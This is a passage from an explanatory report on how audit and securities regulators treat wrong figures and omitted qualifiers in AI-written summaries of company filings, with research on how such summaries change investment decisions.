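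More specific rules could follow. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) lists a research project on what the PCAOB may need to do about the growing use of technology-based tools by auditors and the companies they audit. In August, the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, recommended continuing that research (*Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting*, 2026). Dozens of letters to the PCAOB put AI at or near the top of the problems it should address, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* reports that clear guidance on the practical use of AI was among the main requests.

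Research is an early stage, and a research project may not lead to a rule. The PCAOB revised its agendas around the start of October (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*). The board's latest proposal, from November 3, concerns the letters that auditors write to reassure underwriters, not AI.

### QC 1000

The PCAOB's new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. It requires audit firms to identify their specific risks and design policies and procedures to guard against them, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of Quality Control Standard* (2025). A firm whose auditors rely on model-written summaries would have good reason to treat a faulty summary as one of those risks.

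The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 with an effective date in December 2025, and in August 2025 it postponed that date by a year (PCAOB, 2025). The board adopted amendments on September 9, 2026, and the SEC approved them on November 2, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The amendments left the effective date unchanged (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

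QC 1000 is binding because Rule 3400 in the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards (Amended)* requires registered firms and the people associated with them to comply with the applicable quality-control standards. Firms that must evaluate their quality-control system report the result on *Form QC*, where they also name the people responsible for the system.

Two of the amendments that the PCAOB (2026) adopted could affect how firms deal with faulty summaries. One narrows the duty to look for repeated failures. Suppose a firm uses the same summarizing tool on 200 audits and discovers that the tool dropped an important clause in one of them. The firm must consider whether the other 199 have similar deficiencies only if the omission led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Dropping an important clause would probably meet that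 test. But a firm that judged the omission harmless would not have to consider the other audits, even though the tool may have made the same mistake on some where it mattered more.

The other amendment lets a firm count its backup measures when it decides whether its quality-control system has a deficiency. If the tool omits a decision from the board minutes but auditors also read the minutes, the firm can count that reading. This resembles the FRC's trade-off between the quality of a tool and the extent of review, and it has the same weakness, since a backup reduces the risk only to the extent that it works.

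### COSO's advice to companies

Managers of US public companies, like auditors, must answer for figures, and they have to assess their companies' internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep errors out of the accounts. Many use a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private initiative of five accounting, finance and audit associations. COSO released advice on applying its 2013 framework to generative AI on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026).

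*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) recommends human corroboration in proportion to the risk and a named owner for each tool. Its central principle is that people should treat a model's output as claims that need validation. How much evidence a company should keep depends on whether it relies on the output. For example, a model might match accounting entries to invoices. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the model's matches, the company relies on the model and should document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and keep enough evidence to show that the control works. If an employee redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items, the company does not rely on the model in this sense and may need less evidence.

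Human review can range from full re-performance to risk-based sampling of exceptions. To re-perform a summary of Wexcombe's 10-K, a reviewer would reread the filing, decide what belongs in a summary and work out each figure again. This can catch every kind of error, including omissions, but uses up most of the time the model saved.

Sampling exceptions takes much less work, but exceptions are items already flagged as doubtful. Silent errors are not flagged, so a reviewer who samples only exceptions will never see them. Emett also recommends regular quality reviews of a sample of transactions and periodic comparison of summaries with their sources. Those reviews can catch silent errors if the sample includes unflagged summaries.

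Confidence thresholds are a common way to select exceptions for human review. In one of Emett's examples, a tool that reconciles accounts posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. It sends all other entries to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of the new results is then checked.

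The method works only if low-confidence claims are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the broker sends reviewers the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores, a tenth of the total. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, those claims would contain about four of the 40 errors. For the broker to meet its limit, they would have to contain at least 35, and the reviewers would have to find every one. Models can be confidently wrong, as Emett acknowledges and GPT-4 Turbo's earnings forecasts showed, so someone has to validate a threshold by comparing the scores with known errors before relying on it.

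For summaries, Emett recommends having a person review any that a company uses for strategy or shows to outsiders, requiring citations for the model's claims, and checking that the sources are complete and up to date. In the accompanying example, a marketing team has a model summarize competitors' product launches. One data source stops updating, and the summaries silently omit a major competitor's new product. A reviewer who compared each summary with the material the model received would not have caught the omission.

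One suggested measure is the percentage of summaries that reviewers correct. It is easy to collect but ambiguous, because it falls both when the model improves and when reviewers stop paying attention.

In another of Emett's examples, people catch an omission without reviewing the model's output line by line. A tool records expected expenses based on past invoices, but it fails to record a monthly cost after the supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing. The accounting team notices when it compares actual and expected amounts at month-end. A broker could similarly compare each summary with last year's results and analysts' forecasts. This might expose a wrong margin, but it would rarely catch a plausible figure close to the right one.

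### Binding rules, advice and tolerable errors

| Source | Who it is for | Status | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 2710 | Auditors of US public companies | Binding | Material inconsistency with the financial statements |
| ISA 720 | Auditors in countries that have adopted it | Binding there | Material inconsistency or misstatement |
| Amendments on technology-assisted analysis | Auditors of US public companies | Binding | Sufficient appropriate evidence |
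| QC 1000 | Firms that audit under PCAOB standards | Binding from December 15, 2026 | Reasonable assurance of quality |
| FRC guidance | Technical teams at UK audit firms | Advice | Appropriate confidence |
| COSO guidance (Emett) | Companies and their auditors | Advice | Tolerances that each company sets |

UK audit firms must have a quality-management system that gives reasonable assurance that their work meets professional standards. The FRC's guidance suggests how to meet that duty when using AI, but firms can choose another way. The FRC notes that its two examples may not show the best approach.

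None of these documents sets a tolerable error rate. The FRC leaves the number of deficiencies and their individual significance to professional judgment. Emett expects companies to define acceptable error levels on several measures, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, but suggests no values.

There is good reason for this reluctance, because a single rate treats trivial and serious errors alike, and a firm could meet it and still publish a serious one. But without a number, two firms can test the same tool, find the same errors and reach opposite decisions, and an outsider has no standard for judging either. Firms could reduce the problem by writing down their error limits before testing, with a stricter limit for errors that change a trend or present a missed target as met.

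## What securities regulators ask of firms that use or publish summaries

Securities regulators, like audit regulators, do not set a tolerable error rate, but they decide who is accountable for an error that reaches investors. In the US, this depends mainly on who published the error.

### One wrong figure, four publishers

Suppose a model's summary gives Wexcombe's operating income as $587.5 million instead of $577.5 million, which hides the missed forecast. A reader concludes that the company did better than expected, buys the shares and loses money when the price falls. The summary could have come from any of four publishers:

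| Publisher | Main US rules | What usually makes the publisher liable |
|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe itself | SEC Rule 10b-5, against fraud | A material misstatement, made knowingly or recklessly |
| A broker | FINRA's rules on communications and supervision | A false or misleading statement, or a poorly designed system of supervision |
| An investment adviser | Fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act | Carelessness can be enough for the SEC |
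| A data vendor | Mostly its contract with the customer | Whatever the contract provides |

Rule 10b-5 applies to all four. It forbids untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. But the SEC or an investor who sues must prove that the publisher meant to deceive or was reckless. A company that did not know its model had changed a digit has a good defense, unless it ignored signs that the tool was unreliable. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, but a half-truth can. Reporting Wexcombe's 12.0% margin without the insurance recovery looks more like a half-truth than silence.

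Wexcombe's officers have further duties if the wrong figure appears in a 10-K or 10-Q. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that get accurate information into its reports. If a model drafted the MD&A and nobody compared it with the income statement, the officers would have to ask whether those controls worked. Management's yearly assessment of internal control over financial reporting is narrower because it concerns the financial statements. The certifications don't cover an 8-K, so they wouldn't apply to a wrong figure in the earnings release, but Rule 10b-5 still would.

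An investment adviser owes clients care and loyalty, and for some violations the SEC has to prove only negligence. An adviser who bought Wexcombe for a client because of the $587.5 million would have to explain why nobody opened the filing. Misra (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, that adding human oversight is often the answer to such risks. Shaw (2026) says in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have adopted clear policies on that oversight.

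The data vendor probably has the fewest legal duties to the reader. The Advisers Act exempts publishers of genuine financial publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to newsletters that gave no personal advice. A vendor that sells every subscriber the same summary could try to rely on the exemption, and its contract may exclude liability for errors.

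A broker that passes the vendor's summary on to customers can't rely on the vendor's position. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applies its rules to third-party technology, including AI features in products a broker already uses. FINRA's communications guidance also holds brokers responsible for outside content they have "adopted" or become "entangled" with. Its examples are presentations that a broker sends customers to, pays for or helps arrange. A licensed summary in the broker's own app would very likely count as such content.

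### What the broker may publish

FINRA's communications rule, *2210. Communications with the Public*, forbids brokers to make any false or misleading claim. It also forbids them to publish anything they know, or have reason to know, contains an untrue statement of a material fact. The first ban doesn't require knowledge that the claim is false, so the broker could breach it by stating the $587.5 million figure even if everyone at the firm believed it.

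The rule also bars a broker from leaving out a material fact or qualification if the omission makes the communication misleading in context. A summary that reports the 12.0% margin without mentioning the insurance recovery closely fits that description. The broker could mention the recovery in a footnote only if doing so did not hinder an investor's understanding.

An invented forecast is a less obvious case. FINRA generally bans predictions of investment performance but allows reasonable forecasts of a company's operating figures, such as sales, if the communication gives a sound basis for evaluating them. A forecast of capital spending that appears nowhere in Wexcombe's filing has no such basis.

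FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each brokerage firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, with written procedures and qualified supervisors. The firm bears final responsibility. A reasonable system can still miss an error, so one wrong figure in a published summary does not prove that the firm broke this rule. A firm can also break the rule by having no procedures, even if it has never published an error.

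FINRA can discipline the broker under either rule. The customer who lost money would need to bring a separate claim, usually in FINRA's arbitration forum. If the broker also used the model to recommend the shares to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest would require the broker to act in that customer's best interest when making the recommendation.

### Who has to approve a summary

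Rule 2210 sorts written communications by audience. A summary that a broker sends to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a registered principal (a supervisor with the required FINRA qualification) must normally approve it before use. A summary sent to 25 or fewer in that period is correspondence, which the broker must supervise but need not approve in advance. Procedures are also more flexible for communications that go only to institutional investors.

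As an exception, the broker can supervise retail communications like correspondence if they neither make a recommendation nor promote its products or services. A principal would therefore have to approve a summary that urged customers to buy Wexcombe's shares, but perhaps not a plain account of the results containing the same wrong figure. The plain account may do as much harm, since readers can still conclude from the figure that they should buy.

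Chatbots make the categories harder to apply. A summary that a chatbot writes for one customer is correspondence, but it may become a retail communication if the chatbot gives the same text to 26 customers in a month. The broker may not know in advance which rule will apply.

Even where a principal must approve a summary, Rule 2210 does not require the principal to compare every number with the filing. FINRA's reviews give a rough idea of what principals miss. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA received 1,315 communications containing certain rankings or comparisons of investment funds, and 176 (about 13%) did not comply with its rules, according to its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). A principal must approve each communication before a broker files it with FINRA, so principals had presumably approved all 176. FINRA considers the rate relatively low. The figure is not an error rate for numbers, because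 noncompliance can also mean a missing disclosure or an unbalanced comparison.

The rule's record-keeping duties help once someone finds an error. A broker must keep a copy of each retail communication and record the dates of its use, the name of the principal who approved it or the person who prepared or distributed it, and the source of any table or chart.

### FINRA's suggestions for AI tools

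FINRA has applied these rules to AI without writing new ones. In May 2024, it confirmed that brokers are responsible for what they send out, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Its June 2024 notice listed possible uses of generative AI, including drawing on SEC filings and earnings call transcripts for information about a company.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on December 9, 2025, greatly expanded its discussion of generative AI, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The FINRA report created no new obligations, but the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) expected FINRA to prioritize the topic in its examinations.

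FINRA's report *GenAI* ranks summarization as brokers' most common use of generative AI. It defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that the model presents as fact. This definition is broader than the one Cao and colleagues used, so the 12.0% margin without its qualifier could count as a hallucination because it is misleading.

The report suggests that brokers consider:

- testing a tool's accuracy, reliability, integrity and privacy
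- storing prompts and outputs
- recording which version of a model they used, and when
- having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors

FINRA introduces these as things firms "may want to consider", but lawyers sometimes turn them into firmer advice. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* tells firms to require approval of AI-assisted content before use, and human sign-off on recommendations AI has generated or summarized. It links the sign-off to FINRA's "expectations", a stronger term than FINRA uses here.

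The suggested records would be most useful after a complaint. If a customer reported that a summary gave the wrong operating income, the broker could find every summary that the same version of the model had written and check those first. Without the records, it might have to recheck all 500. But the broker couldn't use the records to find an error that nobody had noticed.

Regular checks could reveal an error in a summary, though FINRA does not specify how many outputs to check or how many errors should stop a broker from using a tool. A small check can easily miss rare errors. If 99.8% of claims are right and errors are independent, a reviewer who checks 50 random claims without making a mistake has about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

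FINRA published its next annual report on December 7, 2026. A quarter of its member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. The report emphasizes AI agents, which can carry out several steps with little or no human involvement and may compound hallucinated errors. For example, an agent could misread Wexcombe's operating income, use the wrong figure to rank Wexcombe above its competitors, and draft a message to customers about the ranking. A reviewer who saw only the message might not think to check the original figure.

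FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents include detailed activity logs, limited access to the firm's systems, no access to trading or payments, and clear authority to shut an agent down. Only the logs would help someone trace a misreading, since the others limit what an agent can do after making an error.

### A proposal to relax approval in advance

In July 2026, FINRA proposed in Notice 26-14 to drop the requirement that a principal approve each retail communication before use. Each broker would instead write its own procedures for deciding which communications need prior approval. Brokers that did not review everything in advance would have to train their staff and monitor compliance. All brokers would have to keep evidence that they had carried out their procedures. The ban on false and misleading statements would not change. FINRA accepted comments until September 11.

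One argument for the change is the volume of summaries. A principal who spent ten minutes on each of the broker's 500 summaries would need about 83 hours, but customers want to read them within minutes of an earnings release. Commenters also told FINRA that approval by a principal fits badly with the extensive use of AI to review communications. FINRA accepts that AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if the broker vets, tests and monitors them. Principals could then focus on the riskiest communications.

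That argument depends on brokers being able to tell which communications are risky. The proposal lists eight factors to consider, including the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications, whether the communication makes a recommendation, and any history of concerns that reviewers or regulators have identified. A plain summary of Wexcombe's results would look low-risk on most of these, and there would be no history of concerns if nobody had noticed the earlier errors. The list is not exhaustive, so brokers could add the tool's measured error rate, but none of the listed factors requires them to measure it.

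The proposal may change little for plain summaries, because many of them already don't need advance approval. It matters more for summaries that include a recommendation, which a principal must currently approve before customers see them.

### Wrong output and false claims about AI

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a firm's AI does or falsely claiming to use AI. In January 2025, for example, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had overstated how far its drive-through ordering system worked without people. Such cases offer little guidance on how the SEC would treat a broker that described its summarizing tool honestly but published a wrong figure. Debevoise cites AI washing to warn firms to describe their AI tools accurately in marketing.

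If a broker advertised that it verified every figure in its summaries but did not, the advertisement would be false even if every summary were correct.

The SEC is unlikely to start a separate enforcement campaign on the accuracy of summaries soon. It has a "back to basics" enforcement agenda under its chairman, Paul Atkins. Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC’s “Back to Basics” Era*, warns brokers not to take this as a change in what regulators care about. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, describes examination priorities in which conflicts over fees, complex products and cyber risks feature prominently. The older rules on misleading statements would still cover a misleading summary, but they don't specify how much checking of a model's output is enough.

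### Europe

European regulators also rely mainly on existing rules. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires the information that investment firms give clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, said in a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services that firms' management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI. It relies partly on rules that make senior managers personally accountable.

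The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These would settle some of the questions that FINRA leaves open, but they don't apply to an ordinary tool that summarizes company filings. In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers judging whether individuals are creditworthy and pricing their life or health insurance. The EU has postponed the requirements for listed uses to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices to August 2028, but the broker's tool is in neither group.

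Another part of the Act may apply to published summaries. A firm that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. It is debatable whether one company's quarterly results are a matter of public interest. The firm need not disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A broker whose reviewer overlooked the wrong operating income could therefore publish the summary without telling readers that a model wrote it.

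## The case that omissions do more harm than wrong figures

Securities rules forbid misleading omissions as well as false statements, but most methods for checking summaries test only for false statements. Some researchers argue that these methods target the wrong errors, because a summary can mislead readers even when every claim in it is correct. Comparing each claim with the filing won't reveal a missing fact, because the summary contains no claim about it.

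Suppose a summary reports that Wexcombe's revenue rose 9.2% to $4.81 billion, that operating income was $577.5 million and that the operating margin fell from 14.0% to 12.0%. Every figure is right, but the summary leaves out the insurance recovery. A reader who expects the same revenue and margin next year will forecast operating income of $577.5 million, which is 20% more than Wexcombe earned without the recovery. By comparison, the false figure of $587.5 million was 1.7% too high.

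The FRC counts omission as a separate kind of deficient output, but a reviewer still needs a way to find out what is missing.

### How often a summary changes a decision

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary leads to the same investment decision as its source. The test used 300 MD&A sections from 10-Qs and 297 earnings calls, all from S&P 100 companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini condensed each document into 20 bullet points.

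Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investor. Each read a document or its summary and estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull") or something in between ("neutral"). Their instructions were to ignore anything they knew about the company from elsewhere.

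The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the model's decision. A decision counted as changed if the summary led to a different outcome from the original. They also measured how far the probabilities moved, by adding up the differences and halving the total. With invented numbers for Wexcombe, the calculation looks like this:

| Text | Bear | Neutral | Bull |
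|---|---|---|---|
| Full MD&A | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Summary without the recovery | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Distance = ½ × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.25

Here the decision changes from bear to neutral. If the bear probability from the summary had been 0.45, the decision would have stayed bear and the shift would have appeared only in the distance.

Models do not always reach the same decision twice, so the researchers also had them reread the originals. On average across the two models, rereading changed 7.0% of the decisions on MD&As and 5.7% of those on earnings calls. Reading the summaries instead changed 31.5% and 24.9%. Summarizing seems to account for roughly 24 percentage points of the changes for MD&As and 19 for calls. The average distance was about three times as large with the summaries as with rereading.

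The decision also depended on which model wrote the summary. Any two of the four models tested led to the same decision on only about three-quarters of the documents. Some tended to push decisions toward bear and others toward bull. Two brokers that license different models could therefore give their customers different impressions of the same filing, even if neither summary contained a false claim.

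### The missing qualifiers

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a language model split the documents into single facts and classify each as headline, context or boilerplate. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a fall in operating income. Context facts affect how to read a headline, such as a comparison, a cause or a warning that something will not recur. Wexcombe's insurance recovery would count as context.

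Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&As but only 9% in the summaries. Its share fell less for earnings calls, because they were shorter and more of their facts fit into 20 bullet points.

The researchers then took the summaries that had changed a decision, added some of the omitted facts and had the model decide again. Adding contextual facts restored the original decision in 37% of the MD&A cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% with contextual facts and 19% to 27% with the others. The other facts served as a control because a longer text or a fresh reading can also reverse a decision.

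For MD&As, the gap of about 20 percentage points between context and other facts is good evidence that missing qualifiers cause some of the changed decisions. However, most of the changed decisions did not change back even with the context restored. Some of those may stem from missing headline facts or errors in the summaries.

The design may also exaggerate the role of qualifiers. The labeling model was told to consider whether removing a fact would change how the decision model interpreted a headline. Facts chosen this way were likely to affect decisions when restored. The summarizing instructions also allowed exactly one fact per bullet point, which ruled out a bullet such as "The operating margin was 12.0%, helped by a one-off insurance payment." GPT-5.4-mini had to use up a separate bullet for each qualifier, which an ordinary request for a summary does not require.

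Other experiments show omissions more directly. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a settlement payment or a loan condition, into filings by 12 US companies. A model then took length-limited notes on each filing, section by section. The notes omitted the inserted risk in all 24 tests with short filings of 2,000 tokens, and in 21 of 24 tests with filings of 128,000 tokens. They also omitted the disclosure in all 12 tests that used real disclosures in complete 10-Ks. The model had filled its notes with revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each section. Many notes broke off in mid-sentence at the length limit, so a higher limit might have kept some of the disclosures. A researcher at FutureSearch who compared model summaries of 10-Ks across the S&P 500 found that they tended to focus on business descriptions and missed critical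 information, though this is one reader's judgment.

Random omissions do less damage to comparisons between companies than systematic ones. If a model mostly drops qualifiers from long filings, companies that write long filings will look more certain than they are. William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal study this kind of distortion in *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, revised in July 2026. They distinguish omission from injection, which presumably means adding content that the source lacks. According to LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they had four models (GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B) summarize 10-K risk factors and earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024, and examined how the rates of both errors influence the summaries.

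### Two ways to keep the qualifiers

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one, contextualization, keeps the limit of 20 bullet points but tells the model to give each number with the comparison that makes it meaningful and to include any caveat that materially changes the interpretation.

The other remedy, Agentic Context Compression, starts with two such summaries, one from GPT-5.4-mini and one from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An AI agent looks for points where they conflict, searches the original for the relevant passages and makes at least four checks. It then chooses the summary that overstates less, or the one that covers more if both overstate to a similar degree. The agent is not allowed to edit the summary, because in early trials its edits tended to damage the context.

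In one example, Lockheed Martin's management told analysts that it could not yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile defense program. One summary called Golden Dome and munitions "the main new upside" and left out a warning about possible further charges on older programs. The other kept both the uncertainty and the warning. The agent chose the second summary, which led Gemini to the same neutral decision as the original, whereas the first would have led it to "bull".

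| What the model read | Changed decisions, MD&As | Changed decisions, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Contextualized summary | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Summary chosen by the agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Contextualization clearly helped with MD&As, reducing the share of changed decisions by 11.7 percentage points with Gemini and 8.8 with Claude. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Its smaller gains on earnings calls could be due to chance.

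The agent beat contextualization on both types of document, but by margins so small that they could be due to chance. Its summaries of the 300 MD&As cost $9.07 in total, compared with $8.06 for contextualization and $6.69 for ordinary summaries. A broker could therefore get most of the agent's benefit by rewriting one instruction.

The benefit might be smaller outside the experiment, because the contextualization instruction in effect described the test in advance. It told the summarizer that another model would choose between bear, neutral and bull, and asked it to preserve that decision. Even so, about one decision in five changed with either remedy.

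### Whether a changed decision is a worse one

Small language models made the decisions in this experiment, and they had to ignore everything outside the text. A human investor may know the company or open the filing. But a summary's framing of its source can also influence people. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that participants were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a positively framed model summary of a review than after reading the original. Buying a consumer product is a simpler decision than buying shares, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

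The summaries also kept only about 4% of the text. This is severe but not unusual, since the stronger models' summaries in the study by Cao and colleagues kept 1% to 3% of an average MD&A. Lee and colleagues varied the limit from 5 to 40 bullet points for 150 documents. Higher limits reduced the shift in probabilities, but decisions still changed far more often than on rereading.

A more serious problem is that nobody knew which decisions were right. The experiment treats the decision based on the full document as the standard, but a model that reads a long filing may overlook the qualifier too. Liu and Liu compared a model's judgment with and without the risk they inserted. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the risk raised the model's estimated probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. The effect became indistinguishable from that of neutral text somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens,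 a range that includes the average MD&A in a 10-K. Yet when asked about the risk directly, the model could still report it for all 12 companies at 128,000 tokens. With more capable models, the effect on judgment persisted in longer filings.

A summary that changes a decision might therefore correct it. Results from a commercial forecasting product that Lee and colleagues describe suggest that summaries can make decisions better or worse. They measured how closely the product's predictions for S&P 100 companies matched the ranking of actual returns in the next quarter. With summaries chosen by the agent, this correlation was 8.3% higher than with the original documents and 23.8% higher than with ordinary summaries. These figures imply that the correlation was about 13% lower with ordinary summaries than with the originals. Because the agent's summaries beat the originals, preserving the decision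 from the original cannot always be the right goal. The researchers report only relative changes, however, and a large relative change in a weak correlation may mean little in practice.

The experiment shows that a broker could remove every false claim from its summaries and still mislead some of its customers. It does not show whether omissions do more harm than wrong figures. Testing that would require having the same models read summaries with planted numerical errors.

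### Summaries that inform better than the original

The opposing view is that most of what a summary leaves out is not worth keeping. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) argue in *Bloated Disclosures* that long filings overwhelm investors with limited time and that companies may use irrelevant detail to obscure bad news. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize about a fifth of all MD&As and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. On average, the summaries were about 25% as long as the MD&As and 30% as long as the calls.

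The researchers scored each text by counting positive and negative words from a standard financial word list. They tested how well the scores explained share price movements in the days around the disclosure. The summaries' scores explained the movements considerably better than the originals' scores did. The summaries also amplified the tone of the originals, whether positive or negative. One possible reason is that the model removed cautious phrases that were largely boilerplate.

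Researchers defined "bloat" as the share of a document that a language model's summary cuts. Disney's bloat peaked with its November 2022 earnings call, when the chief executive spoke at length about anniversary celebrations after a poor quarter. The model reduced nearly two paragraphs on celebratory events to one short sentence but kept the operating losses. Across companies, bloat tended to be higher after losses and was associated with less efficient share prices. If companies hide bad news in long texts, short summaries may reveal more of it than they omit.

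The conflict with Lee and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The summaries in the earlier study kept about six times as large a share of an MD&A, which leaves more room for qualifiers. Counting words also favors summaries, because it treats a standard warning about future risks and a specific warning about an insurance recovery as equally negative. Removing 50 standard warnings can improve the score on average even if the model also removes the specific warning that mattered. A score that tracks the market's reaction more closely does not prove that readers of the summary will make better decisions. The January 2024 draft by Kim and colleagues carries a notice that they are reevaluating their data, methods and conclusions.

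Some evidence also suggests that summaries have not made the market as a whole better informed. *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) reports that errors in analysts' consensus forecasts and disagreement between analysts both increased after AI-generated summaries of earnings calls were introduced. The findings are preliminary, and other changes in the same period might explain part of the increase.

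### Filings drafted for machine readers

Omissions can also start with the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), some companies now draft filings so that models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. The article names no company, but it describes a class exercise by Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, that shows how this could work. Students try to get a more favorable response from a model by reordering a filing's paragraphs and sections without changing the content. Order can matter because some models pay less attention to the middle of a document. Another group then tries to undo the bias.

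Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 favors the start of an MD&A, which is the kind of weakness that such reordering exploits. Real companies have less freedom than Levy's students because the SEC prescribes the order of topics in a 10-K. But Wexcombe could still open its MD&A with revenue growth and mention the insurance recovery in the middle of a long discussion of costs. The filing would be complete and accurate, so a checker that relies on it would find nothing wrong.

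*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts that companies will withhold more information once investors rely on AI, partly because hallucinations make it harder to notice that a company has stayed silent. Companies whose disclosures were more exposed to AI processing did reduce their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Comparing a summary with its source cannot reveal information that the company left out of the source.

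A broker can defend itself against reordering by shuffling the paragraphs, as Cao and colleagues did, and summarizing the filing again. If only one of the two summaries includes the recovery, the difference is probably due to its position. This test fails if both summaries omit the recovery.

### Listing the facts before reading the summary

Research on medical notes suggests that it hardly works to give a second model the filing and the summary and ask whether anything is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took notes on medical consultations and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They then tested whether eight versions of a model judge rated the faulty note below the intact one. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

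The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had found a similar weakness in the simpler task of identifying passages deleted from a document. The task became harder when fewer passages were missing, so omissions may be especially hard to detect for a broker whose summaries rarely leave out anything important.

Fox and colleagues got better results when they had a model list the facts in the source and then check the note for each one, rather than search for omissions directly. Checking each fact separately detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. Doing everything in a single request detected 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, and a filing contains far more facts than a medical consultation.

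For a filing, the reviewer or program should write the list before seeing the summary, so that the summary does not influence what seems important. The list can start with items that matter for almost every company, such as one-off gains and changes in trend. The company's own reconciliation of GAAP and non-GAAP figures is a good source, because it shows which items management considers exceptional. Applied to the summary of Wexcombe above, a short list gives this result:

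| Required fact | Present in the summary? |
|---|---|
| Revenue and its change from last year | Yes |
| Operating income and its change from last year | Partly, since the 6.4% fall is missing |
| One-off items in operating income | No |
| Operating margin without one-off items | No |

Asking the model specific questions helps at this stage. Liu and Liu found that a model took the inserted risk into account again if it first answered a question about that risk and could see its answer when it decided. At 128,000 tokens, the risk then raised the estimated probability of selling by 8.5 percentage points. A program could prompt the model to check every filing for one-off gains in operating income, but such prompts would not cover types of problem that nobody had anticipated.

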